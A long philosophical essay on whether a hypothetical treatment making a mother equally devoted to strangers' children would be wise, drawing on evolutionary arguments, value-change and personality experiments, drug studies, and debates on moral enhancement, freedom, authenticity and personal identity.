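One possible explanation is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. When food was scarce, the benefits of a more active brain might not have justified the extra energy it used, but many people could now easily eat the extra calories. Parents' circumstances have changed too. If a mother in a small band of hunter-gatherers did not feed her child, perhaps nobody else would have, and she could not help a child a thousand miles away. Schools and hospitals now provide some of what a child needs, and a small donation can help a distant stranger. These changes favour somewhat less partiality. But babies still need someone devoted to them, and modern children depend on their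 parents for longer, so it would be rash to conclude that mothers no longer need to be partial at all.

Selection may also have failed to produce a trait because human aims differ from reproductive success. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Our ancestors might have suffered for being too compassionate, for example by sparing enemies who later attacked them, or by helping people who could not return the favour. Those effects would have reduced an individual's fitness, but they may be what the rest of us would want. The drug passes their test because we can see why selection did not produce the trait, and we don't mind the reason.

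The impartiality treatment resembles this drug but is harder to justify. If selection favoured partial parents because their children were more likely to survive, making a mother impartial could lead to her child's neglect, sickness or death. She cares about preventing that at least as much as she cares about strangers. Helping strangers can serve human aims even when it reduces reproductive success, but keeping one's own children alive generally serves both. The mother would also impose much of the risk on her daughter, whereas a person who takes the compassion drug accepts the risk herself.

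The remaining explanation is that selection could not produce the improvement. Selection can't favor a harmful step because it leads to a later benefit. A smaller appendix becomes infected more easily than a larger one, so selection may be unable to remove the organ gradually even if people would be better off without it. Selection also can't favor a change that helps only if many individuals make it together. Peacocks as a species would probably do better with smaller tails, but a single peacock with a smaller tail would not find a mate.

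Partiality may be a trap like the peacock's tail. In the earlier example, ten impartial parents each divided ten weekly hours equally among ten children, so every child got ten hours. Suppose that one parent starts giving all her hours to her own child. That child now gets

(9 × 1) + 10 = 19 hours,

while each of the other children gets nine. If the extra care helps children to survive and they inherit the tendency, partiality will spread. Selection would therefore have removed impartiality even if it had been better for the children as a group. People can do what selection could not, by making an agreement and enforcing it. The example shows only why impartiality would not have evolved, though, since it assumes that an hour from a neighbour is as good for a child as an hour from her mother.

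There are plausible explanations for why evolution did not give us the greater concern for strangers that a treatment could produce. The most obvious explanation for why it did not make a mother love her child less is that the child would have been more likely to die, and this is a reason to refuse a treatment that reduces her love.

### Powell and Buchanan's criticism

In *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, Powell and Buchanan (2011) reject the comparison of evolution to a master engineer. They argue that natural selection works under severe constraints and that deliberate genetic modification could overcome many obstacles to human good. In an interview quoted by a critic in The New Atlantis, Buchanan says that opponents of enhancement see a person as a delicately balanced whole, so they are almost bound to expect any attempt at improvement to end in disaster.

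They also object to basing caution on why a trait evolved. They think this assumes that selection shaped nearly every trait for some advantage. Even a correct history is only indirect evidence of what altering the trait now would do. They would look instead at how the trait develops in an individual and what else depends on it.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that they don't assume evolution produces the best possible design, since they are looking for places where it didn't. If they overestimate evolution, they will wrongly flag too many proposals, so a proposal that passes should inspire more confidence. This answers the charge that they trust evolution too much, but not the worry that a plausible evolutionary history may be wrong or incomplete. Someone could correctly explain why selection favoured partiality and still not know whether people learn to care about strangers by first loving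 a particular parent or child. If they do, weakening that love might eventually weaken concern for everyone. Settling this would require studying how concern for others develops.

Powell and Buchanan themselves think appeals to the wisdom of nature are partly right, and they want suitable rules of caution for genetic modification. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about which evidence should make people cautious.

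### Whether the new values would last

Selection would continue after a change. Suppose that 90 per cent of people become impartial and that children always inherit their parents' values. Impartial parents spend more time on other families and have 1.8 children each on average, while partial parents have 2. There are nine impartial people for every partial one at first, and each generation this ratio falls by a tenth. After *n* generations it is

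9 × 0.9ⁿ,

which drops below 1 when *n* reaches 21. In five or six centuries, the impartial would be a minority, without anyone having argued against them.

Real values also spread by persuasion. Monks have no children, yet monasteries have recruited new members for well over a thousand years. A value that leads people to have fewer children can last if it attracts enough converts, but it then depends on other people having children.

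Bostrom's paper on future evolution raises the more general worry that people who spend part of their time on music, friendship or play may lose ground to competitors who spend all of theirs on whatever helps them multiply. He thinks preventing this might require global coordination, which brings back the problem of who would be in charge. Robin Hanson argues in "On Evolved Values" that selection should in the long run favour creatures who want descendants directly, rather than the many things that once led to having them. Bostrom and colleagues likewise joke that evolution might eventually overcome contraception, if people come to want as many children as possible.

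None of this shows that lasting values are better, since cruelty might last too. But a reformer who wants the world to be more impartial in a thousand years needs a plan for making impartiality last. A moderate change that people can combine with raising families may achieve more than a change to complete impartiality that dies out.

### Comparison with unplanned change

Values change even when nobody plans it, so refusing a planned change does not keep them as they are. Hanson thinks this unplanned change has become dangerous. In "Beware Cultural Drift" (2024), he argues that humans owe much of their success to cultural evolution, in which people copy whatever seems to work. A person can try a new tool alone but can't easily try a new norm, because the neighbours will disapprove. Norms and basic values therefore improve mainly when whole cultures compete and the less successful ones shrink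 or copy the others.

Hanson argues that a few centuries ago the world had many small cultures, and famine, disease and war quickly eliminated those with harmful values. Most cultures have since merged into a few large ones, which are rich and peaceful enough to survive bad values for a long time. Their values also change faster than before. Because there is less variety and selection is weaker, he expects the changes to be harmful more often than not. His main evidence is that birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. He thinks insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, may eventually take over.

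One objection is that Hanson measures success by survival and growth, which are not the same as goodness. A woman who has one child because she loves her work has not made a mistake just because her culture will shrink. Hanson can answer that most people want some of what they value to outlive them, and that it won't if nobody is left to value it. That seems right, but it supports raising birth rates or making other cultures want to copy one's own, not returning to old values in general.

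Recent changes were also probably not mere drift. People argued for the abolition of slavery and for women's right to vote, often against fierce opposition, and they gave reasons that still seem good. Hanson could reply that every culture finds its own values well supported, just as the mother would probably be glad of the treatment afterwards. This is a fair warning against self-congratulation, but it applies equally to the values of older cultures. Those cultures survived famine and war, but they often owed part of their success to conquest.

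If Hanson is even partly right, people should compare a proposed change with where values are heading without it. If parents are slowly becoming less attached to their children anyway, refusing the impartiality treatment will not preserve the attachment, and someone who values it may need to act to protect it. If parents are becoming more partial, a mild treatment might only keep their partiality at its current level. Hanson's argument also counts against giving everyone the same new values at once, because no other culture would be left to show what had gone wrong.

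### A small trial

Bostrom and colleagues do not want their question about evolution to replace clinical trials. If a change passes these checks, a trial would be the sensible next step. It should begin with a few adult volunteers and a small dose, such as one that lowers the weight a mother gives her daughter from 100 to 80 by making her care more about other children. The children should also have a say, since they would live with the results.

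The effect should wear off after a few months unless the girl renews it. If it lasted until she chose to stop, she would be making that choice with values the treatment had already changed. The trial should also be short, because she can't get that time back.

Before the first dose, the mother should write down what would make her stop, such as a missed hospital appointment or her daughter asking more than once why she is never at home. She should also give someone who is not taking the treatment, perhaps the girl's grandmother, the power to end it. Otherwise the mother might later decide that the missed appointment had not mattered much. If all goes well, she can consider going from 80 to 60, but she should first set new conditions and ask again whether she would accept where the steps are leading.

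## Choosing a method and finding out what it changed

No treatment can yet lower the weight a mother gives her own child from 100 to 80. But psychologists and doctors have tried to change people's values, personalities and moral judgements in other ways. Some of these attempts have had measurable effects, though it is often harder to tell what they changed.

Suppose the mother finishes a course of treatment and says that other people's children now matter more to her. Her final values may have changed, so that she wants those children to get well, for its own sake, more than she did before. She may feel a sharper pang when she sees a sick child without giving sick children any more weight in her decisions. She may have come to believe something new, such as that the boy in the next bed never has visitors. She may also just be in a good mood, or be saying what she guesses the doctors hope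 to hear.

### Half an hour of persuading oneself

Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, tried to make students value benevolence more. In three experiments with 142 undergraduates, one group spent half an hour on exercises about helping. According to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of such experiments, these students read evidence about the benefits of caring for others, went through a checklist of kind acts, described a time they had helped somebody, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence is important. A comparison group did exercises about how flexible personality is.

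Russo and colleagues give the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. The students' ratings of benevolence rose by a *d* of 0.53, and the figure for their willingness to volunteer was 0.64. Four weeks after the exercises, their benevolence ratings were still up by 0.43.

That is a lot for half an hour's work. But the students had just argued in writing that benevolence matters, so giving it a low rating a few minutes later would have been awkward. The result after four weeks is therefore more convincing than the immediate one. Willingness to volunteer is closer to behaviour than a rating is, although offering to help is easier than turning up.

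The students may not have become more impartial even if their values did change. This research mostly follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes benevolence (concern for people one is close to) from universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Schwartz's questions about benevolence cover friends, family and possibly acquaintances, "but certainly not strangers", as *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* points out. So a mother could score higher on benevolence by becoming more devoted to her daughter.

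Benevolence and universalism can also move in opposite directions. Russo and colleagues describe a simulated space mission in which four people lived in a sealed facility for 180 days. Their benevolence rose while their universalism fell. A sample of four is weak evidence, but someone who depends on three companions for six months could plausibly come to care more about them and less about everyone else.

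Raising universalism would be closer to what the impartiality treatment does. One experiment in the review raised it (*d* = 0.40) by showing viewers scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives away his savings and goes to live alone in Alaska. Universalism includes concern for nature, so the scenes may have increased viewers' concern for nature more than their concern for strangers.

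Russo and colleagues found 25 experiments in 14 articles and concluded that people's values can be changed deliberately. However, most participants were students, and only two of the experiments tested people again weeks or months later. Some of the methods also relied on deception. In one experiment, researchers showed participants a made-up ranking of values and said it came from their peers. Participants then rated the top values as more important than before and the opposing values as less important. In another, people who read a message attacking equality then thought less favourably of it. Techniques like these could make people more selfish as well as kinder. Arieli and colleagues, to their credit, did not use fake feedback.

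### Setting out to change one's personality

According to Russo and colleagues, people are generally satisfied with their values and have little motivation to change them, as goal preservation would predict. They are less satisfied with their personalities. Hudson and colleagues (2018) report that about 85 to 95 per cent of participants say in questionnaires that they want to change some trait. Psychologists usually measure the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism, also called negative emotionality).

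A trait is a tendency to think, feel and act in certain ways, so it can change while a person's final values stay the same. A shy man who learns to start conversations may have wanted friends all along.

In *Volitional personality trait change*, Hudson and Fraley (2015) followed people for 16 weeks in each of two randomised experiments. Those who wanted more of a trait at the start tended to report increases in that trait, and in the daily behaviour that goes with it, over the following weeks. Hudson and Fraley also tested two ways of helping people change. Teaching people to form implementation intentions, which are specific plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that", helped, while the other method had no effect.

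Hudson and colleagues later compared making such plans with carrying them out, and found that carrying them out, rather than making them, predicted change. For example, resolving to phone a friend doesn't make someone more outgoing if they never call. In *What the World Needs Now*, Baumsteiger (2019) also had people practise. Her 116 adolescents and young adults watched an uplifting video, did things for others and reflected on how these acts related to their values. They became more helpful, and the effect persisted at a later follow-up.

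The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, raised several doubts about Hudson and Fraley's results. Nobody had asked the participants' friends or families whether they had changed, and it was unclear how long the changes would last. Something else, such as pressure from other people, might have caused both the wish to change and the change.

A much larger trial did ask friends and families. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, studied 1,523 adults who each chose a trait to increase or decrease. For three months, a chatbot on their phones gave them exercises and encouragement, while a comparison group waited to start. Those who were coached reported more change in the direction they chose (*d* = 0.52). Friends, relatives and partners also noticed a change in those who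 tried to increase a trait (*d* = 0.35), but not in those who tried to decrease one. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended, although the University of Zurich cautioned that they might not be permanent.

The people who wanted to decrease a trait mostly wanted to feel less negative emotion. The trial can't show whether they worried less in ways their friends couldn't see or had only begun to describe themselves differently. It also has little to do with caring about strangers. Allemand and colleagues (2024), in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, report that 26.7 per cent of participants chose to reduce negative emotionality, 26.1 per cent to become more conscientious and 24.6 per cent to become more extraverted. Fewer than a quarter chose any other goal.

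A more recent trial used a test that is harder to influence deliberately. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, gave 165 adults aged 19 to 78 an eight-week course on coping with stress and dealing with other people. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, average emotional stability rose from 2.86 to 3.22 among younger participants and from 2.85 to 3.28 among older ones. A year after the course, the averages were 3.24 and 3.35 among the 100 people still taking part.

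The researchers also measured how quickly people could sort words when "me" and "calm" shared a category. People who automatically think of themselves as calm should do this quickly. Scores for emotional stability on this test did not improve, though scores for extraversion did. The participants may have learned to cope with stress before their automatic associations changed, or they may only have learned to call themselves calm.

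Küchler and colleagues left the comparison with people on the waiting list out of this analysis because they had published it separately. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the course. People often sign up for help when life is unusually hard, and many would feel better a few months later anyway. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026) reports that traits also change more over a lifetime than most people expect, but that this natural change doesn't guarantee that people can change a trait on purpose.

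### Drugs and moral choices

In 2010, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity in the brain. They then asked about dilemmas such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. Volunteers on citalopram were more likely than those on a placebo to call the killing forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid.

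Critics worried that such a drug might make people worse. John Harris and Sarah Chan asked whether Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a plane, would have done so if he had been more averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence then available concerned hypothetical harm to innocent people, often in cases where people disagree about what is right, so it would be rash to infer that the drug would stop anyone from tackling a terrorist, which nearly everyone thinks is right.

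In a later experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) let people earn money in exchange for real electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. Most people are more reluctant to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Citalopram made people more reluctant to cause either kind of harm. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, reduced altruism, according to the review *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*.

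Because these choices cost money, they are better evidence than answers about imaginary killings. But they don't show that people on citalopram cared more about the victim. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes the hypothesis that serotonin helps make people hold back when they expect something bad to happen. If so, citalopram might make a person hesitate to cause harm without making her more eager to prevent it. Researchers could test this by letting people stop a shock already on its way, since someone who only hesitates more would be no quicker to step in.

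Either way, the drug is very different from the impartiality treatment. A single dose affected how people weighed a stranger's pain against money. A mother who became more reluctant to hurt anyone could still favor her daughter whenever doing so hurt nobody.

### Psychedelics and appetite drugs

Some of the best evidence on psychedelics and personality comes from people with depression. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* (2026) reviews studies of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. In one, patients whose depression had not responded to other treatments took two doses. Three months later they were less neurotic, more extraverted and more open, but no more agreeable.

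A randomised trial compared psilocybin therapy with escitalopram, a common antidepressant, over six weeks. The review gives these estimates of how much the patients changed:

| Trait | Psilocybin | Escitalopram |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.63 | −0.38 |
| Disagreeableness | −0.47 | −0.26 |
| Impulsivity | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Openness | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The similarity between the columns suggests that much of the change came from recovering from depression, or from the attention that all the patients received. Neuroticism questionnaires measure how often people feel sad or worried, so a depressed person who gets better will score lower even if she wants the same things as before. The evidence is mixed for agreeableness, the trait closest to concern for others, which improved in the trial but not in the earlier study. These results don't show that psilocybin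 makes people care about strangers as much as about their families.

Appetite drugs are the clearest case of a treatment that weakens a desire. Semaglutide imitates a gut hormone that makes people feel full. In a trial published in 2021, nearly 2,000 adults with obesity or excess weight received it or a placebo for 68 weeks, along with advice on diet and exercise. Those on the drug lost about 15 per cent of their weight, compared with about 2 per cent on the placebo. Some participants were followed for a year after they stopped taking the drug, and they regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost. A 2025 trial tested semaglutide for nine weeks in 48 adults with alcohol use disorder. Those who took it craved alcohol less and drank less in a laboratory test, but they did not drink on fewer days.

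Many people who take semaglutide already wished they wanted food less. The drug brings their appetite closer to their second-order desires, as a cure for craving would for Frankfurt's unwilling addict. It can do this without making them value health more. The mother doesn't wish she loved her daughter less, so a drug that weakened her love in this way would change her in a way she doesn't want.

### A woman who feels little pain or fear

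Jo Cameron, whom Pearce would like scientists to study, came to the attention of pain researchers at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that normally hurts a great deal. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) describe her history in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh, and very hot chillies gave her just a "pleasant glow". She scored 0 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire and 0 out of 29 on a depression questionnaire, and she said she had not panicked even in a recent car accident.

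The *FAAH* gene produces an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron is missing a short stretch of DNA near this gene, in a region the researchers named *FAAH-OUT*. She also has a common variant of *FAAH* that makes the enzyme less active. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the average of four people tested for comparison.

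Her family provides some evidence that the missing DNA matters. Her son also lacks it but doesn't have the variant, and he is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter have the DNA and feel pain normally. The evidence about her calmness is weaker, because it consists mainly of two questionnaires and her own account, and because plenty of people without the deletion are calm.

Cameron has reached old age cheerful and active, so a person can live a long life with very little pain or fear. But we can't tell from her case how often this goes well, because pain researchers would probably never have met someone with the same deletion who died young from an injury she hadn't noticed. Cameron herself had severe hip damage that she said was painless. She has also long had memory lapses, though nobody can be sure from one person that the deletion causes them.

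We also learn little from Cameron about changing values. She has apparently been this way all her life, so we can't compare her with an earlier self, and the researchers did not measure whom she cares about or how much. Drugs that block the enzyme have not reproduced her condition either. One failed to relieve pain in people with arthritis, and another caused acute neurological illness in a trial and killed a volunteer.

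### Telling changed values from changed answers

If the mother did take a treatment, her behaviour on the ward could help to reveal what it had changed.

| What the treatment changed | What she might do |
|---|---|
| Only her answers | Say that every child matters, but spend no more time on the others |
| Her mood | Be kinder to everyone until the mood passes |
| A belief | Keep the boy in the next bed company until she learns that his aunt visits every day |
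| The strength of a feeling | Find his crying harder to bear, and perhaps ask for a quieter room |
| A final value | Arrange help for him even if she will never see him again |

Choices that require a sacrifice are the best check on what people say. In the virtual reality study *Expanding the empirical study of virtual reality beyond empathy*, participants could donate part of their $10 payment to the United Nations Refugee Agency. They didn't know that the researchers would later pay everyone in full and make a donation themselves. But even the full $10 is a small sacrifice, and a person might give it away just to look generous.

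In *Altruism in governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen gave randomly chosen officials in Pakistan training about the usefulness of empathy. The trained officials became twice as likely to donate blood, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. This is impressive because giving blood is demanding and the blood would go to strangers. But because the training stressed usefulness, it may have changed the officials' beliefs about what empathy achieves rather than what they wanted for its own sake.

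Reports from other people are a second check, and they often disagree with what people say about themselves. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (2026) found that nearly all the apparent effects of life events on personality appeared either in people's own reports or in those of people who knew them, but not in both. A husband who knows his wife is taking the treatment may also see the change he hopes for, so it would be better to ask a nurse who doesn't know which mothers are taking it.

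She would need to observe untreated mothers too. Suppose the treated mothers spend four hours a week helping other families before the trial and seven hours during it. If mothers on a waiting list go from four hours to six over the same period, perhaps because the ward has become busier, the treatment accounts for only

(7 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 1 hour.

The nurse should also record how much time each mother spends with her own child, because an extra hour for other families could replace an hour of television or an hour with her child.

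It also matters whether a change lasts after the method stops. If the students in the benevolence experiment had gone back to their old ratings the next day, the exercises would probably have changed only what was on their minds. But a change that ends with the treatment isn't necessarily superficial. The impartiality treatment is reversible, so the mother's concern for strangers might disappear when she stopped taking it, even if that concern had been a final value until then. If her concern also disappeared during the treatment, whenever helping became inconvenient or nobody was watching, that would be evidence that it wasn't a final value.

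### How far the methods are from impartiality

None of these methods comes close to making a mother care about strangers as much as about her own child. The benevolence exercises may have changed a value, but probably the wrong one for this purpose. Personality coaching mostly changed how people felt and behaved, or how they described themselves, and the drugs affected harm, mood or appetite. These results don't show whether a drug would leave the mother less free than coaching would.

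Some people are unusually impartial. Psychologists use the term *extraordinary altruists* for people who have made large sacrifices for strangers, such as donating a kidney. According to *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, they help close and distant people at similar rates. But nobody made them this way on purpose, and helping at similar rates in an experiment is not the same as loving every child as one's own. According to the same paper, universalism may be only moderately related to everyday helping, and benevolence only marginally, so a method that raised both scores might change behaviour on the ward less than the scores suggest.

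For now, there is better evidence for methods that would change what the mother does than for methods that would change how much she loves anyone. If she is ashamed of having pushed ahead of a sicker child, she could use the kind of plan that helped Hudson and Fraley's participants: "If a sicker child is waiting, I will tell the nurse to take that child first." She would then have to carry it out, and the nurse could see whether she did.

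## Whether the change leaves a person free and the same

A mother who plans to tell the nurse about a sicker child overrules one of her feelings but still has it, whereas a treatment would change the feelings themselves. Some people object to such a treatment even when the new values are better and the method works. They fear that it would make her less free, that her new values would not really be hers, or that she would no longer be the same person. Her daughter could also object that she had been counting on her mother as she was.

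### The dispute over moral enhancement

Moral enhancement means deliberately giving people better motives or getting them to behave better. Teaching a child to share is an example, but most of the dispute is about drugs and genetic changes. Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that human moral psychology evolved in small societies where everybody knew each other and tools could affect only nearby things and the near future. People's sense of justice still largely covers only their own group, but some people now control nuclear weapons, and many more may soon be able to make biological ones.

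Persson and Savulescu add that it is easier to do harm than good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Moral education has improved people only slowly since Confucius and Socrates, so Persson and Savulescu want research into biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They admit that such methods may come too late.

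Persson and Savulescu think that some evolved motives have become dangerous, which could be true whether or not their origin discredits them, so this is not a debunking argument. But the danger they describe has little to do with the impartiality treatment, since a mother who favours her daughter does not put cities at risk. If one person in a million were willing to commit mass murder, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. Because they would be among the last to volunteer for treatment, an enhancement meant to stop them would probably have to be compulsory. Persson and Savulescu would welcome weaker family ties only where those ties lead to nepotism or other unjust favouritism. Pushing one's own child ahead of a sicker one would count as such favouritism, but sitting up all night with one's child would not.

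Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, replies that the only reliable ways to make people better are upbringing, education and improvements to thinking in general. He borrows a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". For Harris, the ability to do right is worthless without the freedom to do wrong. He does not object to laws and arguments, which give people reasons to behave well, but he does object to measures that would make bad behaviour impossible.

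Harris also doubts that adjusting emotions would work, because he thinks prejudice usually rests on false beliefs that education can correct. Douglas (2011) replies in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that gradual exposure can cure a fear of spiders without correcting any belief about spiders. Education might do even less for the mother, who already knows that the other child suffers as much as her daughter does and still feels the pull towards her daughter.

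Douglas uses the example of a judge called James to show that a drug could leave freedom intact. James grew up among racists and rejects their views, but he knows that feelings left over from childhood still incline him to give African-American defendants harsher sentences. A drug that weakened those feelings would let him follow his own judgement more easily, so it is hard to see what freedom he would lose. Douglas contrasts this with a treatment that gives someone a powerful new desire to donate to charity. That desire might restrict her freedom, because it could interfere with her judgement much as James's bias interferes with his.

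People already change their feelings without improving their reasoning. Douglas mentions a man who keeps cheating on his partners and decides to stay away from the places that tempt him. He could also tell his friends he will never again go to a certain bar, so that he would be embarrassed if they saw him there. Hardly anyone would say that he had wronged himself. The mother could do something similar by asking the girl's grandmother to take her to the hospital.

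### A change the mother chose

If the mother chooses the impartiality treatment herself, knows what it will do and can stop it, most of what Harris fears is absent. She can still push ahead of a sicker child, although she is less inclined to. People who give a kidney to a stranger may feel unusually strong concern for others, and nobody thinks this makes them unfree.

Harris has come close to conceding the point. Persson and Savulescu had earlier suggested making men more like women in their capacity for sympathy, which they think is greater in women on average. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they report that Harris later proposed much the same thing and saw no reason to think women less free than men. Whatever the truth about the averages, sympathy alone does not make a person less free.

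In a later reply, *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything could be a moral enhancement if it stopped people from choosing for themselves to try to be good. The mother who is ashamed of what she did at the hospital and asks for help has made that choice, but a child whose parents selected the same trait for her before birth has not. Harris's question is therefore much harder to answer in the child's case.

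How the treatment works also matters. If it only weakened the panic that made the mother push ahead, it would resemble the judge's drug, because she already thinks the sickest child should go first. If it gave her an overwhelming urge to help every child on the ward, it would be closer to the sudden desire to give to charity. And her love for her daughter, unlike the judge's bias, is something she wants to keep. Douglas's case therefore supports a narrow treatment better than one that removes all partiality. Douglas thinks some love of family helps people be moral, and that an enhancement would have to adjust such feelings to the right degree instead of eliminating them.

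Persson and Savulescu argue more generally that moral enhancement can't reduce freedom. They say that if people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, a well-judged treatment only makes it more common for people to be determined to do what they think good. If people can't be free in that case, their freedom limits how effective the treatment can be. But the same argument would apply to a secret drug that made people think obedience was good, and that drug would clearly make them less free. Even people who think freedom is compatible with determinism usually add that the causes must be of the right kind.

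A better reply is that the mother would still respond to reasons. Persson and Savulescu say that a person with a greater capacity for sympathy feels more of it when something calls for it, such as a child in pain, and not at random. On this account, the treated mother should stop worrying about the boy in the next bed if she learns he is only pretending to be ill. If she can't stop, the treatment has given her a compulsion.

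The hardest cases for Harris's opponents are those in which a person really can't do wrong. Persson and Savulescu adapt an example from Harry Frankfurt by supposing that a mechanism in the mother's brain would change her mind if she were about to push ahead. She decides to wait her turn for her own reasons, so the mechanism never operates. They think she deserves as much credit as anyone else who waits. Harris compares her to someone in a room who doesn't know the door is locked and who is certainly not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that if the person in the room wants to stay, she stays freely. Both sides seem to be right, because the mother waits freely but doesn't have the option of pushing ahead.

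Whether she should mind lacking the option depends on what it is worth. Persson and Savulescu also imagine a "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes people's minds only when they are about to commit a terrible act such as murder, torture or rape. Harris finds it horrific and compares it to selling oneself into slavery. In *Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine would undermine freedom and say that it isn't a moral enhancement in their sense, but they think it might still be justified. Douglas similarly points out that anyone who stops a murder restricts the murderer's freedom, and is right to do so. Pugh (2017) observes in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that the critic still has to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than people doing right.

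This defence doesn't work for the impartiality treatment. The treatment would mostly prevent a mother's harmless devotion to her child, and the freedom to be devoted is valuable. She keeps that freedom only if she can stop the treatment and can still see why she might want to. If she came to love other children as well and began to spend less time at home, she would still understand what her daughter had lost. If her love for her daughter faded, she might see no reason to stop, so she would keep her freedom only if the effect wore off by itself, as in the small trial.

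### Whether the new values would be her own

A person can act freely on a value and still wonder whether it is authentic, meaning really her own. According to Frankfurt, a desire's authenticity depends on whether she now identifies with it, for instance by wanting it to guide what she does, and not on its origin. On this view, the treated mother's concern for strangers would be her own if she was wholeheartedly glad to have it.

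Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a well-known case against this view. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth now identifies with her work as fully as Ann does. Yet Ann's devotion to philosophy seems to be her own in a way that Beth's, which the dean imposed, does not. Since the two women are now alike in this respect, the difference has to lie in how they acquired their values.

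The case doesn't show that every direct change is inauthentic. Beth's change was inauthentic because the dean bypassed her own ability to decide what to care about, whereas the mother would use that ability in choosing the treatment. John Christman proposed a test of this sort in 1991. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way she acquired it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to what was happening. Beth would surely have resisted, but the mother would not, unless the doctors had misled her about the treatment.

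Some people would want a stricter test, which counts a person's values as her own only if she reached them through reasons. Values produced by the treatment would fail this test, but so would most of what she cares about now. She didn't reason her way to loving her daughter, and she learned fairness from her parents before she could have argued with them. Since the test wouldn't count her love for her daughter as her own, it is a poor way to protect that love from a drug.

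Still, changing through reasons gives a person knowledge that a treatment may leave out. A mother who comes to care about the boy in the next bed by visiting him can say what she has found in him, for example that he is funny and frightened of the dark. A treated mother might care just as strongly while knowing nothing about him. Her concern would be real but rather impersonal until she went to see him.

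The treatment could also make the mother approve of her new values, as brainwashing can make a zealot grateful for it. Sotala's essay *Technology Will Destroy Human Nature* describes how this could happen gradually. Someone who finds permanent bliss unappealing has a bad day and adjusts his brain to feel a little better all the time. After that, permanent bliss doesn't seem so bad, and he adjusts his brain again.

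Asking the mother again after the treatment has worn off would help. She might say that she had been at her best, or that she had felt like a stranger in her own house. Her old values will have returned by then, so this answer isn't neutral either. But if she wanted the change beforehand, endorses it during the treatment and still endorses it afterwards, the treatment can't be the only explanation for her approval. Beth would fail this test because she didn't want the change beforehand.

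Friends are not much better able to say which mother is the real one. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two earlier experiments with 803 Americans. The participants read about people who had changed and judged whether the change reflected the person's "true self", the deepest part of who someone is. They were more likely to say it did if the change was morally good. Liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in changes that suited their own values. So if one friend says the treatment has hidden the real mother and another says it has brought her out, they may only be disagreeing about whether parents should be partial.

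### Moral change and being the same person

"She's not the woman I knew" is an ordinary thing to say about someone whose values have changed. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, investigated which mental changes make people say such things. In one experiment, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has had part of his brain replaced after an accident, and rated whether the patient is still Jim, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not). The average rating was 2.3 if nothing else had changed, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories of his life or his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience.

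In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait and changed nothing else. They rated how different a person would be after taking each pill, from 0 per cent (the same person) to 100 per cent (completely different). Their average ratings were as follows.

| Kind of trait removed | Judged change in the person |
|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7% |
| Personality | 51.8% |
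| Desires and preferences | 40.4% |
| Memories | 39.2% |
| Perception | 37.7% |

Changes for the better also made a person seem different. Removing psychopathy scored 73.6 per cent, and removing empathy for people who suffer scored 64.3 per cent. A cured psychopath might therefore seem a very different person and also closer to his true self, so judgements about how much someone has changed shouldn't be confused with judgements about his true self.

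Other researchers have mostly confirmed that moral traits matter a great deal to whether someone seems like the same person. Feldman and Wong (2025) describe their replication in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* as successful. But moral traits may not be unique in this respect. *The Aesthetic Self* found that a change in a person's taste in music or art can have a similar effect when each participant considers only one change.

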